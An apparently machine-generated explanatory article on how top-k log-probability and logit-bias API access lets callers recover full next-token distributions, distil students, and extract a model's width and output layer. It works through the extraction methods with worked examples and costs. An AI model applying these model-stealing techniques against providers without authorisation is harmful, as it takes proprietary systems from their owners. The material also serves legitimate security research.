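# Top-k log-probability APIs as partial access to a language model for distillation

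## What a language model API returns and what distillation needs

Top-k log-probability access is a form of partial access to a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Companies that keep such models private sell access to them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a text to the company's servers and receive the model's continuation. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the few most likely next words. Developers can use these numbers to judge how confident an answer is. They can also use them to imitate the model through distillation, a standard method for training one model to copy another using these probabilities. Full distillation uses the probabilities of all possible next words at every step of the text, but an API returns only a handful.

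### One prediction, step by step

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the full set of them, of size V: 32,000 in Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 in GPT-4, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. At each position in a text, the network condenses everything so far into a hidden vector, a list of d numbers. In the LLaMA models this hidden dimension d runs from 4,096 to 8,192. The last layer of the network, the output layer, is a matrix W with V rows and d columns. Multiplying W by the hidden vector gives V raw scores, one per token, and these are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

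pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V))

Suppose a toy model has five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. After the text "The cat sat on the", its hidden vector is (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 0.641 | −0.44 |
| sofa | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.236 | −1.44 |
| floor | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| roof | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.032 | −3.44 |
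| moon | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.004 | −5.44 |

The logit of "mat" is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4, and its exponential is 54.60. The exponentials of all five logits add up to 85.16, so the probability of "mat" is 54.60 / 85.16 = 0.641. The model samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

Each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, here 4.44, the logarithm of 85.16. The gap between two log-probabilities therefore equals the gap between the two logits, so an API hides very little by returning log-probabilities instead of logits. Most APIs do this, according to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024). The five logits also depend on only two hidden numbers, so they cannot vary freely. In real models, too, the hidden size d is far smaller than the vocabulary size V.

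### What the caller sees

With text-only access, the caller of the toy model receives a single word, most often "mat". The caller could estimate the probabilities by repeating the request, but this would take many requests because "moon" comes up only about once in 230 draws.

An API with top-2 log-probabilities returns −0.44 for "mat" and −1.44 for "sofa". The caller converts these to probabilities of 0.641 and 0.236 and subtracts both from 1, which leaves a tail mass of 0.123 for everything else. The API does not reveal how "floor", "roof" and "moon" divide that 0.123. Commercial APIs have offered a k of 5 or 20, while the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.

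A second setting changes the picture. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, defines a logit bias as a number between −100 and 100 that the caller can have added to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. Its ordinary use is to ban a word or force one. Now let the caller add 6 to "moon". Its logit rises from −1 to 5, which makes it the likeliest token, and the top-2 reply becomes −0.45 for "moon" and −1.45 for "mat". The gap is 1 in favour of "moon". Take away the 6 and the true gap is 5 in favour of "mat", whose unbiased log-probability the caller already knows to be −0.44. So "moon" stands at −5.44, exactly as in the table. One extra request has exposed a token that the top-2 list left out. (The trick needs an API that computes its log-probabilities after adding the bias.)

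Someone who has the weights, meaning the model file itself, can read the whole table directly, including W and the hidden vector.

There are thus three levels of access to a model: text only, gray-box, and full access to the weights. With gray-box access, an API returns some internal numbers but not the weights. Users see fewer values than they would with the weights, and they are also more limited in which text they can get values for. The log-probabilities that OpenAI describes are for the tokens in the model's own reply, while someone with the weights can run any text through the network and read the distribution at every position.

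### What distillation takes from the teacher

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and its usual form. It built on work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, who had compressed large collections of models into single small ones. In distillation, a large model, the teacher, labels each training example with its full set of probabilities, and a smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce them. Hinton and his colleagues argued that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the classifier generalises.

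Their experiments on handwritten digits support this. A small network made 146 errors on the test set when trained alone, and 74 when trained to match the outputs of a larger network, which made 67. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set, having learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

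For language models, the loss that training minimises is the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution p and the student's distribution q, summed over the whole vocabulary:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ), for i = 1 to V

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Full-logit distillation averages it over every position of the training text. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that this requires storing on the order of V values per position, compared with k for a truncated list. The sum also requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. If they don't, probabilities have to be converted between the two vocabularies. The method in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) took about half a second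 to compute each token's likelihood, so its training typically covered about three candidate tokens per prompt.

Hinton and colleagues also divided all the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. A T above 1 gives small probabilities more weight in the loss. At T = 2, for example, the probability of "moon" in the toy model rises from 0.004 to 0.036. Someone with all the log-probabilities can recompute the distribution at any temperature, but a top-2 list is not enough because the new denominator depends on every logit.

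A full distribution gives the student a more precise correction than a single sampled token does. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's i-th logit is qᵢ − pᵢ. Suppose the student starts with a probability of 0.2 for each of the five tokens. Trained on the full distribution, it gets a slope of −0.44 for "mat" (raise it a lot), −0.04 for "sofa" (raise it slightly), and +0.11, +0.17 and +0.20 for "floor", "roof" and "moon". Trained on the sampled word "mat" alone, it gets −0.8 for "mat" and +0.2 for each of the other four, so "sofa" is pushed down as much as "moon". These errors average out over many draws, since "sofa" is itself sampled about a quarter of the time, but each single token gives only a noisy estimate of the full distribution's correction.

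Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, made this precise for a family of simple models that includes logistic regression. They proved that a student trained on a teacher's probabilities reaches the same solution as one trained on plain labels, but with less noise, because its updates lack the variance of the label. The benefit is largest where the label is hard to predict and fades as the label becomes certain. They then trained small GPT-2 students on subsets of web text sorted by entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token distribution is. Distillation reached the target loss in fewer steps on every subset, with the largest saving on the high-entropy ones. They compared distillation with training on the real next word, whereas an API customer without log-probabilities would train on a word sampled from the teacher, but the noise is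 of the same kind. On this account, log-probabilities mainly speed up training, which is useful to a customer who pays per token.

The saving does not always appear. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) compared sampled tokens with full distributions as training targets on agent tasks. The teacher was a model with past experience in its prompt, and the student had to work without that prompt. Sampled tokens recovered on average 84.2% of the gain from the prompt, and full distributions recovered 82.0%. A possible reason, based on the theory, is that when the teacher gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step of an action, one sample already contains almost all the information in the distribution.

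### Doing as well and answering the same

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two aims in copying a model. Accuracy is the share of test questions that the copy answers correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. Someone who wants a cheap substitute cares about accuracy, while someone who plans to search the copy for inputs that will also fool the original needs fidelity.

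Agreement on the top answer is a coarse test of fidelity for a model that outputs a distribution. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) therefore also reported the average KL divergence in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*. In the toy model, a student that gives "mat" 0.90 and every other token 0.025 has the same top token as the teacher, but the KL divergence between them is 0.42 nats, and the student would write noticeably less varied text.

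Matching the teacher more closely does not always make a student more accurate. Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a student with the same architecture, which could in principle have matched it exactly. The student fell far short of that. When they enlarged the training set, the student agreed with the teacher more often, but its accuracy on the test set fell. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports that distillation raised the mathematics scores of a language model student with half a billion parameters by 10.4%. Across the paper's students, however, there was no statistically significant correlation between mathematics scores and agreement with the teacher.

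Training a copy of a model, instead of computing its weights directly, also seems to limit how closely the copy can match the original. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the original's training inputs, its starting weights and the order of its training data. The copies still agreed with the original on only 93.7% of test images, because small numerical differences between runs on the hardware changed the result of training. So when a student trained on top-k log-probabilities differs from its teacher, the missing probabilities may not be the cause. The fair comparison is with a student trained on the full distribution.

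### Copying models through their APIs before 2023

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied how to copy models from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML services that returned a confidence value with each answer. For a logistic regression, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the confidence value, is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. Each query therefore gives one linear equation. A model with n features has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 random queries are enough to solve for them. They used 650 queries over 70 seconds to produce an exact equivalent of a model they had set up in their own Amazon account. They also tested withholding the confidence values as a defense. Extraction still worked, but it took up to 100 times as many queries.

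Later work followed two routes. One was to train a copy on the service's answers, as *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) did for services built on BERT, a public language model from Google. Jagielski and colleagues also took this route, and their results include an early test of a truncated signal. They trained students on the outputs of an image classifier with 1,000 classes, using either all the probabilities or only the top five. Trained on a tenth of the images, the smaller student reached 82.7% with all the probabilities, 83.0% with the top five, and 81.9% with the dataset's own labels. However, the score counted whether the right class was among the student's five best guesses, so it mostly tested the part of the distribution that the truncated signal contained.

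The other route was to solve for the weights, as with the logistic regression. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) obtained near-exact copies of some networks this way. Carlini and colleagues explain that such methods do not carry over to large language models. The methods need finely adjusted numbers as input, but a language model accepts only tokens, and they also rely on the network having a simpler internal design.

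*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) got around this by attacking only the last layer. It considered a company that adds a private layer to the public BERT network to classify texts. The attack is "grey-box" because the attacker knows the public part and can therefore compute the hidden vector for any input. Subtracting one class's log-probability, as returned by the API, from the others cancels the softmax constant and leaves linear equations in the private weights. If the company had left the public part unchanged, a copy made with 1,536 queries, twice the hidden dimension, agreed with the original on every test input. If the company had trained that part further, the attacker's hidden vectors were only approximate, and agreement fell to 82% at best.

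A commercial language model has no public part to start from, and it chooses among a hundred thousand tokens, while those classifiers chose between two or three classes. How close API access to such a model comes to having its weights depends on the answers to three questions. How much of the distribution at each position can the caller see or work out from the API's output? Can the caller obtain it only for the teacher's own replies, or also for text the student has written, as on-policy distillation requires? And how do students trained on this partial signal compare, in accuracy and fidelity, with students trained with access to the teacher's weights?

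## Recovering the full next-token distribution from a few log-probabilities

The trick that exposed "moon" in the toy model works for any token, so a caller can rebuild the whole distribution by repeating it across the vocabulary. Three research groups found efficient ways to do this in late 2023 and early 2024. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao et al. (2023) wanted full distributions so they could reconstruct a hidden prompt from its next-token probabilities. They gave one method for APIs that return two log-probabilities and another for APIs that return only text. Finlayson et al. and Carlini et al. then independently found methods that need far fewer requests.

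### Four new tokens per request

An API might return the five highest log-probabilities, computed after adding the bias. The caller first sends a text with no bias and notes the most likely token, R, as a reference. The caller then resends the text with a bias B on four other tokens. If B is large enough, those four rank above all other tokens and R drops to fifth, so all five appear in the reply.

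Write z for the original logits and y for the log-probabilities in the biased reply. Each log-probability is still the logit minus a shared constant c, so

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − c for each of the four tokens, and y_R = z_R − c.

The caller does not know c, which changes from one request to the next because the bias alters the sum inside the softmax. But c is the same for all five tokens in one reply, and subtraction removes it:

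zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

(Carlini and colleagues print this formula with the sign of B reversed.) The first request gave the true log-probability of R, and adding the gap to it gives the true log-probability of token i.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives "mat" a log-probability of −0.50 after "The cat sat on the". The caller wants the log-probabilities of "violin", "copper", "Tuesday" and "theorem", and adds a bias of 20 to each of their logits.

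| Token | Log-probability in the biased reply | Gap to "mat" in the reply | Gap after subtracting 20 | True log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violin | −0.159 | 11.0 | −9.0 | −9.5 |
| copper | −2.159 | 9.0 | −11.0 | −11.5 |
| Tuesday | −3.659 | 7.5 | −12.5 | −13.0 |
| theorem | −5.159 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −14.5 |
| mat | −11.159 | 0 | (no bias) | −0.5 |

"Violin" has a probability of 85% in the biased reply, but its true probability is about 1 in 13,000. Estimating that by sampling would take tens of thousands of requests, whereas this one request is enough to calculate it and the true probabilities of three other tokens. About 25,000 such requests would do this for the whole vocabulary.

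Morris and colleagues' method for two log-probabilities exposes one new token per request. With k log-probabilities, the reference-token method exposes k − 1 new tokens per request. It requires only that the bias be larger than the gap it has to close. Carlini and colleagues report that, for most models, OpenAI's maximum bias of 100 was enough to reach every token on the prompts they used.

### Why the reference token is worth its place

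The reference takes up one of the five places in every reply, but in principle the caller can do without it. Finlayson shows why in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*. Adding b to the logit of one token multiplies that token's odds, p / (1 − p), by exp(b), because the bias leaves all the other logits unchanged. In the toy model, a bias of 6 gave "moon" a log-probability of −0.45, which is a probability of 0.636 and odds of 1.75. Dividing those odds by exp(6), or 403, gives the original odds without using the log-probability of "mat". The result is 0.0043, which is also the true probability of "moon" after rounding, since odds and probability are nearly equal when both are small.

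The same reasoning works for k tokens at once. If the caller raises k tokens by B, and their probabilities p′ in the reply add up to S, then

pᵢ = p′ᵢ / (exp(B) × (1 − S) + S)

This yields five tokens per request instead of four, so 20,000 requests would cover the vocabulary. However, the formula fails when 1 − S, the total probability of the tokens without a bias, is too small. In the "violin" example it is about 0.00002, which is manageable, but with the maximum bias of 100 it would be smaller than 10⁻³⁹. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so S rounds to exactly 1, the first term becomes zero, and the formula returns the biased probability instead of the true one. A smaller B avoids this but may not raise the rarest tokens into the top five.

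Finlayson and colleagues call the instability severe and recommend going back to k − 1 tokens per request. Carlini and colleagues found that the reference-token method recovered logits to 23.0 bits of precision, on average, at 0.25 requests per logit. The five-token method needs fewer requests in theory, but it took 0.64 per logit and reached only 11.5 bits, because the caller had to repeat requests with a different bias.

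Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API could return slightly different log-probabilities for the same request, possibly because copies of the model were running on different hardware. A caller who mixes replies from several copies gets a distribution that matches none of them. To avoid this, they leave the two most likely tokens unbiased in every request. The gap between those two tokens' log-probabilities stays the same when other tokens are biased but differs slightly from copy to copy, so the caller can use it to sort the replies by copy and assemble each distribution separately. Each reply must include both tokens instead of one, which leaves one fewer place for other tokens, and with four copies the procedure also takes about four times as many requests. They used it on gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and collected nearly 6,000 outputs.

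### One log-probability and a bias of −1

Carlini and colleagues also asked how far a provider could restrict the API before the method stopped working. They considered an API that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only biases of 0 or −1. With those limits, a caller could not boost a rare token enough for the API to return it.

The top token still gives the others away. Lowering the logit of some token t by 1 shrinks its share of the softmax sum to 1/e of what it was, or about 37%. The total falls a little and the top token's probability rises a little. The size of the rise depends only on the probability of t:

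p_t = (1 − exp(y_top − y′_top)) / (1 − 1/e)

y_top is the log-probability of the top token without the bias, and y′_top is its log-probability with the bias. In the toy model, "mat" starts at −0.4445 and moves to −0.4241 when the caller lowers the logit of "roof" by 1. The difference, y_top − y′_top, is −0.0204, and its exponential is 0.9798. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.0202, and dividing by 1 − e⁻¹ = 0.632 gives a probability of 0.032 for "roof", as in the original table.

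The method needs one request per token. Its weakness is precision, because a token with a probability of one in a million changes the top log-probability by only 0.0000006, and rounding in the model or in the API's reply can easily hide a change that small. The method averaged 6.1 bits of precision, the lowest of the six methods that Carlini and colleagues tested, and they note that a caller may have to repeat requests to do better.

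### Text alone

Logit bias is enough to recover the distribution even if the API returns no log-probabilities. At temperature zero, the API returns the token with the highest logit after the bias is added. The smallest bias that makes the API return a given token therefore equals the gap between that token's original logit and the highest one. Morris and colleagues proposed finding that bias by binary search.

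For "moon" in the toy model, the search starts with the range from 0 to 100. Biases of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 all produce "moon", but 3.125 produces "mat", so the gap lies between 3.125 and 6.25. After ten requests, the caller has narrowed it to between 4.98 and 5.08 (the true gap is 5). Each further request halves the interval. Once the caller has a gap for every token, they can use the softmax formula to convert the gaps into probabilities.

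Morris and colleagues tried this search on a copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, set up to behave like such an API. The search recovered useful logits in fewer requests than drawing samples and counting them.

Biasing many tokens in the same request, which OpenAI allowed for up to 300 tokens, takes fewer requests than searching for one token at a time. If the model outputs token k, its biased logit must be at least as high as that of every other token, which gives one inequality for each of them. Carlini and colleagues combined the inequalities from all replies into an upper and a lower bound for each gap, then set the next round of biases at the midpoints. This took 5.4 requests per logit and reached 15.7 bits of precision.

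The midpoints were a poor choice because the top token, whose position the caller already knows, has to beat 300 rivals at once and is almost never returned. When it is returned, the reply lowers the upper bounds on all the rivals together. The improved version sets the biases lower, so that each rival can overtake the top token only if its logit lies in roughly the top 2% of its remaining interval. This gives all the tokens a similar chance of being returned. The improved version needed 3.7 requests per logit and reached 18.0 bits.

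There is little room left to reduce the number of requests. A reply that names one of 300 tokens carries at most 8.2 bits of information, and determining a logit to 18 bits after the binary point within a range of 100 takes about 24.6 bits. Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that any method needs at least about three requests per logit, assuming logits are spread evenly over the range. Real logits cluster, so a method that exploited the clustering might need fewer.

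| Method | Log-probabilities returned | Bits of precision | Requests per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token plus four | 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five tokens, no reference | 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of 0 or −1 | 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | none | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens, midpoint biases | none | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens, balanced biases | none | 18.0 | 3.7 |

For distillation, the last column matters much more than the one before it. When calculating the limit, Carlini and colleagues treat b bits as an error of 2⁻ᵇ in the logit, so 7.2 bits means an error of about 0.007. If every logit were off by that much at random, the KL divergence from the true distribution would be around 0.00002 nats, far below the gap between any realistic student and its teacher. The average is less reassuring for the method with a bias of 0 or −1, because its errors fall mostly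 on rare tokens.

All these methods recover only the gaps between logits at each position, because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the order of the tokens. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found a way to recover the absolute values too. The spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. The caller adds biases that raise two tokens' logits to near such a boundary, so that the choice between the tokens depends on how the sums round, and therefore on the absolute size of the logits. Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the logits, this takes at most 52 requests, and an adaptive version worked on three common programs for running models, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The absolute values don't help a student trained on probabilities, because the softmax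 cancels any shift shared by all the logits.

### The stored-basis shortcut

Finlayson and colleagues found that a caller who has already collected enough full distributions can recover each new one with a small fraction of the twenty-five thousand requests otherwise needed for a single position.

The saving is possible because all the logits at a position depend on only d hidden numbers. Once the caller has stored d linearly independent full outputs, every later output is a weighted combination of them. The caller can solve for the d weights using d measured values, then use the weights to compute the values for the rest of the vocabulary. The caller doesn't need to know W, although the stored outputs reveal it up to a linear transformation.

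The toy model has d = 2, so two stored outputs are enough. The table gives each token's logit relative to "mat". Output A comes from "The cat sat on the", and output B from some other text.

| Token | Stored output A | Stored output B | New output | How the caller gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | measured |
| floor | −2 | −2.5 | −1.5 | measured |
| roof | −3 | −3 | −3 | calculated |
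| moon | −5 | −2.5 | −7.5 | calculated |

For the new text, the caller measures only "sofa" and "floor", and looks for weights a and b that fit both:

−1a − 0.5b = −1.5 and −2a − 2.5b = −1.5

The solution is a = 2 and b = −1. The value for "roof" must then be 2 × (−3) + 3 = −3, and the value for "moon" must be 2 × (−5) + 2.5 = −7.5.

The method would have failed if the caller had measured "sofa" and "moon", because in this model the value for "moon" is always five times the value for "sofa", so the second measurement adds nothing. Something similar happens in real models. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that about d + 1 log-probabilities carry all the information in the distribution. But their system for recovering hidden prompts worked better with d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with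 the first d in the vocabulary, probably because some of those first tokens were nearly redundant. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that around 4,600 log-probabilities are needed, out of 100,277 for the whole vocabulary.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the price of collecting all 4,096 stored outputs with each procedure for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. They assumed V = 100,000, d = 4,096, k = 5 and, for the inconsistent case, four copies.

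| Procedure | Calls per full distribution | Price of 4,096 distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, binary search | 800,000 | $16,384 |
| Five tokens per call (unstable) | 20,000 | $410 |
| Reference token plus four | 25,000 | $512 |
| Four inconsistent copies | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Any later distribution, with the stored outputs | about 800 | – |

The first row's figure of 800,000 calls is too low because it uses a base-10 logarithm. A search that halves an interval of 100 until it is a millionth wide needs 27 steps per token, or about 2.7 million calls in total, which would cost roughly $54,000. The last row assumes five tokens per call, but the stable method handles four, so the count becomes 4,096 / 4, or about 1,000 calls. That is still 25 times fewer than before. The stored outputs remain valid until the provider changes the output layer, and one caller can collect and share them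 with everyone else.

### What a training corpus would have cost

Neither group priced a corpus for distillation. The estimates that follow are calculations from their figures and not results that they published.

Finlayson and colleagues' $512 covers 4,096 distributions at 25,000 calls each, or 102.4 million calls at $0.000005 per call. Once the outputs are stored, recovering a new distribution takes about 1,000 calls and costs half a cent. At one distribution per position, a corpus of 100 million positions would have cost about $500,000. It would also have taken 100 billion calls, or more than three years of uninterrupted requests at 1,000 calls a second.

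| Route | Calls per position | Cost per position | Cost of 100 million positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary, no stored outputs | 25,000 | 12.5 cents | $12.5 million |
| Stored outputs, consistent API | 1,000 | 0.5 cents | $500,000 |
| Stored outputs, four inconsistent copies | 5,500 | 2.7 cents | $2.7 million |
| 100 likeliest tokens only | 20 | 0.01 cents | $10,000 |

These prices assume very short prompts. The $0.000005 price is for a call of about nine tokens, which Carlini and colleagues give as the minimum for gpt-3.5-turbo (two tokens per request plus seven of overhead). Most positions in a training text follow hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the caller must resend all of them with every call. At 1,000 tokens of context, the $500,000 corpus would have cost more than $50 million, unless the provider discounted repeated text.

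The caller cannot avoid the resending by having the model write a long passage and recording the distribution at each position, because a bias that lifts "violin" into the top k also makes the model write "violin", which changes the rest of the passage. Carlini and colleagues found a way to measure several positions in one request. They gave one token the largest bias, so that the model wrote it repeatedly, and gave four others a slightly smaller bias, so that their log-probabilities were returned at every step. This suits an attacker who needs many different hidden vectors and does not care what text produces them, but text that repeats one token is nearly useless as training data for a student.

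The last row of the table was the more practical option. Finlayson's web page describes a variant that starts from the top of the distribution. The first call returns the five most likely tokens, the second pushes those five down with a negative bias and returns the next five, and so on. The caller corrects each batch by multiplying the returned probabilities by the probability left over from the earlier batches. In the toy model with a top-2 API, "mat" and "sofa" leave 0.123. A second call with both pushed far down returns 0.705 for "floor" and 0.259 for "roof", and multiplying by 0.123 gives the true values of 0.087 and 0.032. OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens would have stopped this at about 300 tokens per position, unless the caller switched to another method.

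The most likely tokens are enough for some uses but not others. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, the top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, yet their prompt-recovery system scored 45% lower with only those tokens. The system relied on traces of the prompt in the rare tokens. Rare tokens matter much less to a distillation loss because the KL divergence weights each token by its probability.

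Full recovery was far better suited to measuring a model than to training one. Exact distributions at 1,000 positions are enough to estimate the KL divergence between a student and its teacher, including the tail, while a training corpus needs 100,000 times as many. With stored outputs and short prompts, recovering those 1,000 distributions would have cost about $5.

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block this method. On OpenAI's API, logit bias no longer affects the returned log-probabilities. The text-only search is harder to block because it needs only logit bias. Nazir and colleagues still described such a search as possible on OpenAI's API in 2025, and *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) lists several hosted APIs and model-serving programs that document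 the setting. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the shortcut also works with this search. At 3.7 requests per logit, recovering a full distribution would take about 15,000 calls and cost 7.6 cents at the 2024 price. The corpus of 100 million positions would cost $7.6 million.

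## Recovering the output layer and the model's width

The stored-basis shortcut works because every output of a model is a weighted combination of d others. The same property lets a caller with enough full distributions find d, the model's width, and compute a matrix equivalent to the output layer W. Carlini and colleagues did both for models OpenAI was selling in January 2024. Finlayson and colleagues independently used the same idea to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo.

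### Why the outputs fill only d dimensions

Suppose a caller collects the logits for n prompts and writes them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, with V rows and n columns. Each column is W times the hidden vector for that prompt. If the hidden vectors are the columns of a second matrix H, with d rows and n columns, then

Q = W H

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. By the rank lemma, the rank of Q is at most d, and it equals d if W and H both have rank d.

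Every column of Q is a weighted combination of the d columns of W, so Q cannot have more than d independent columns. If W has rank d, it turns independent hidden vectors into independent columns of logits. H has d independent columns, so Q then has exactly d.

In the toy model, d is 2. The table shows its logits for three prompts, with the hidden vector for each prompt at the top.

| Token | A: (2, 1) | B: (1, 2) | C: (3, 0) |
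|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| sofa | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| floor | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| roof | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| moon | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Column C is twice column A minus column B in every row. The matrix therefore has rank 2, and adding more prompts would not raise it.

This restriction is known as the softmax bottleneck. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096 can produce only a small subset of all conceivable outputs. Finlayson and colleagues call this subset the model's image. The lemma also holds for log-probabilities once the caller removes the softmax constant by subtracting each column's mean.

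### Counting the dimensions

Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no column is ever an exact combination of the others. Callers get around this with the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix as

Q = U Σ Pᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each direction. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. The toy matrix has singular values 9.80, 2.83 and 0, so its rank is 2. In a real model, the values after the d-th are tiny instead of zero, so the caller looks for the sharpest drop.

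Carlini and colleagues show this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, all the singular values were sizeable, and the caller learned only that the width was at least the number of prompts. With more prompts than that, the number of sizeable values stopped growing. The caller doesn't need the whole vocabulary to find the width, d, since slightly more than d tokens per prompt are enough.

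They tested the method on six open models. The last column gives the error in the recovered output layer, which the next part explains.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
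| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

GPT-2 Small is the exception, although the attack correctly measured the number of dimensions the model was using. When Carlini and colleagues looked at its hidden vectors for 10,000 prompts, they found only 757 distinct directions at the model's default numerical precision. At a higher precision all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were so faint that rounding had hidden them.

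The gap between used and nominal width can be larger. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy network with a width of 64 whose inner layer confined the hidden vectors to 40 dimensions. The attack returned 40, and nothing in the result showed that the true width was larger. A measured width is therefore a lower limit on the true one, as long as the outputs are clean. Corrupted outputs raise the measured width, which matters for the estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo below.

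### A working copy of the output layer

The decomposition also yields the output layer itself, in a disguised form. Keep only the d sizeable singular values and multiply both sides of the factorisation by P:

U Σ = Q P = W (H P) = W G

The caller can compute U Σ, which equals W times G. The caller doesn't know G, a d-by-d matrix, because it depends on the hidden vectors.

In the toy model, columns A and B together already form a stolen output layer, with no decomposition needed. This is the true layer written in different coordinates. The row for "mat" is (4, 3.5) instead of the true (1.5, 1), and the hidden vector for prompt C is (2, −1) instead of the true (3, 0). Their product is still 4 × 2 − 3.5 × 1 = 4.5, as in the table.

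Carlini and colleagues checked the accuracy of their copies by solving for the G that brought each copy closest to the true W. The last column of the table above gives the remaining error, averaged over the entries. A randomly initialised matrix would have had an error of about 0.02, 30 to 700 times as large.

A caller can answer questions about the outputs alone without knowing the original coordinates. For example, a caller can find tokens that can never be the most likely one, whatever the prompt. In the toy model, the row for "sofa" is 0.8 times the row for "mat" plus 0.2 times the row for "moon", so its logit is always a weighted average of theirs and can never exceed both. The stolen rows satisfy the same equation: 0.8 × (4, 3.5) + 0.2 × (−1, 1) = (3, 3). Finlayson and colleagues point out that callers can search for such tokens this way without seeing W, and then use them to provoke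 unexpected behaviour.

### From any change of coordinates to a rotation

A caller can narrow down G because nearly all current language models normalise the hidden vector just before the output layer. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common methods, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so every vector has length √d. (The learned scaling of each coordinate that follows can be treated as part of W.) The hidden vectors therefore lie on a sphere. Multiplying by a matrix stretches a sphere into an ellipsoid, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid inside their d-dimensional space.

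Suppose the toy model normalised every hidden vector to length √5, which A and B already have. A point (x, y) in the caller's coordinates corresponds to the true hidden vector (2x + y, x + 2y). Its squared length is 5x² + 8xy + 5y², and this must equal 5. Dividing by 5 gives the equation of an ellipse:

x² + 1.6xy + y² = 1

The caller can find these coefficients without knowing G by fitting a curve to measured points. Prompts A and B lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third prompt, with the true hidden vector (−1, 2), would lie at (−4/3, 5/3), and three points determine the three coefficients. The coefficients give the caller the product GᵀG, and any two matrices with the same product differ only by a rotation or a mirror image. This reduces the four unknown numbers in G to one angle, plus the choice of mirror image. For a width of 4,096, the number of unknowns falls from 16.8 million to 8.4 million.

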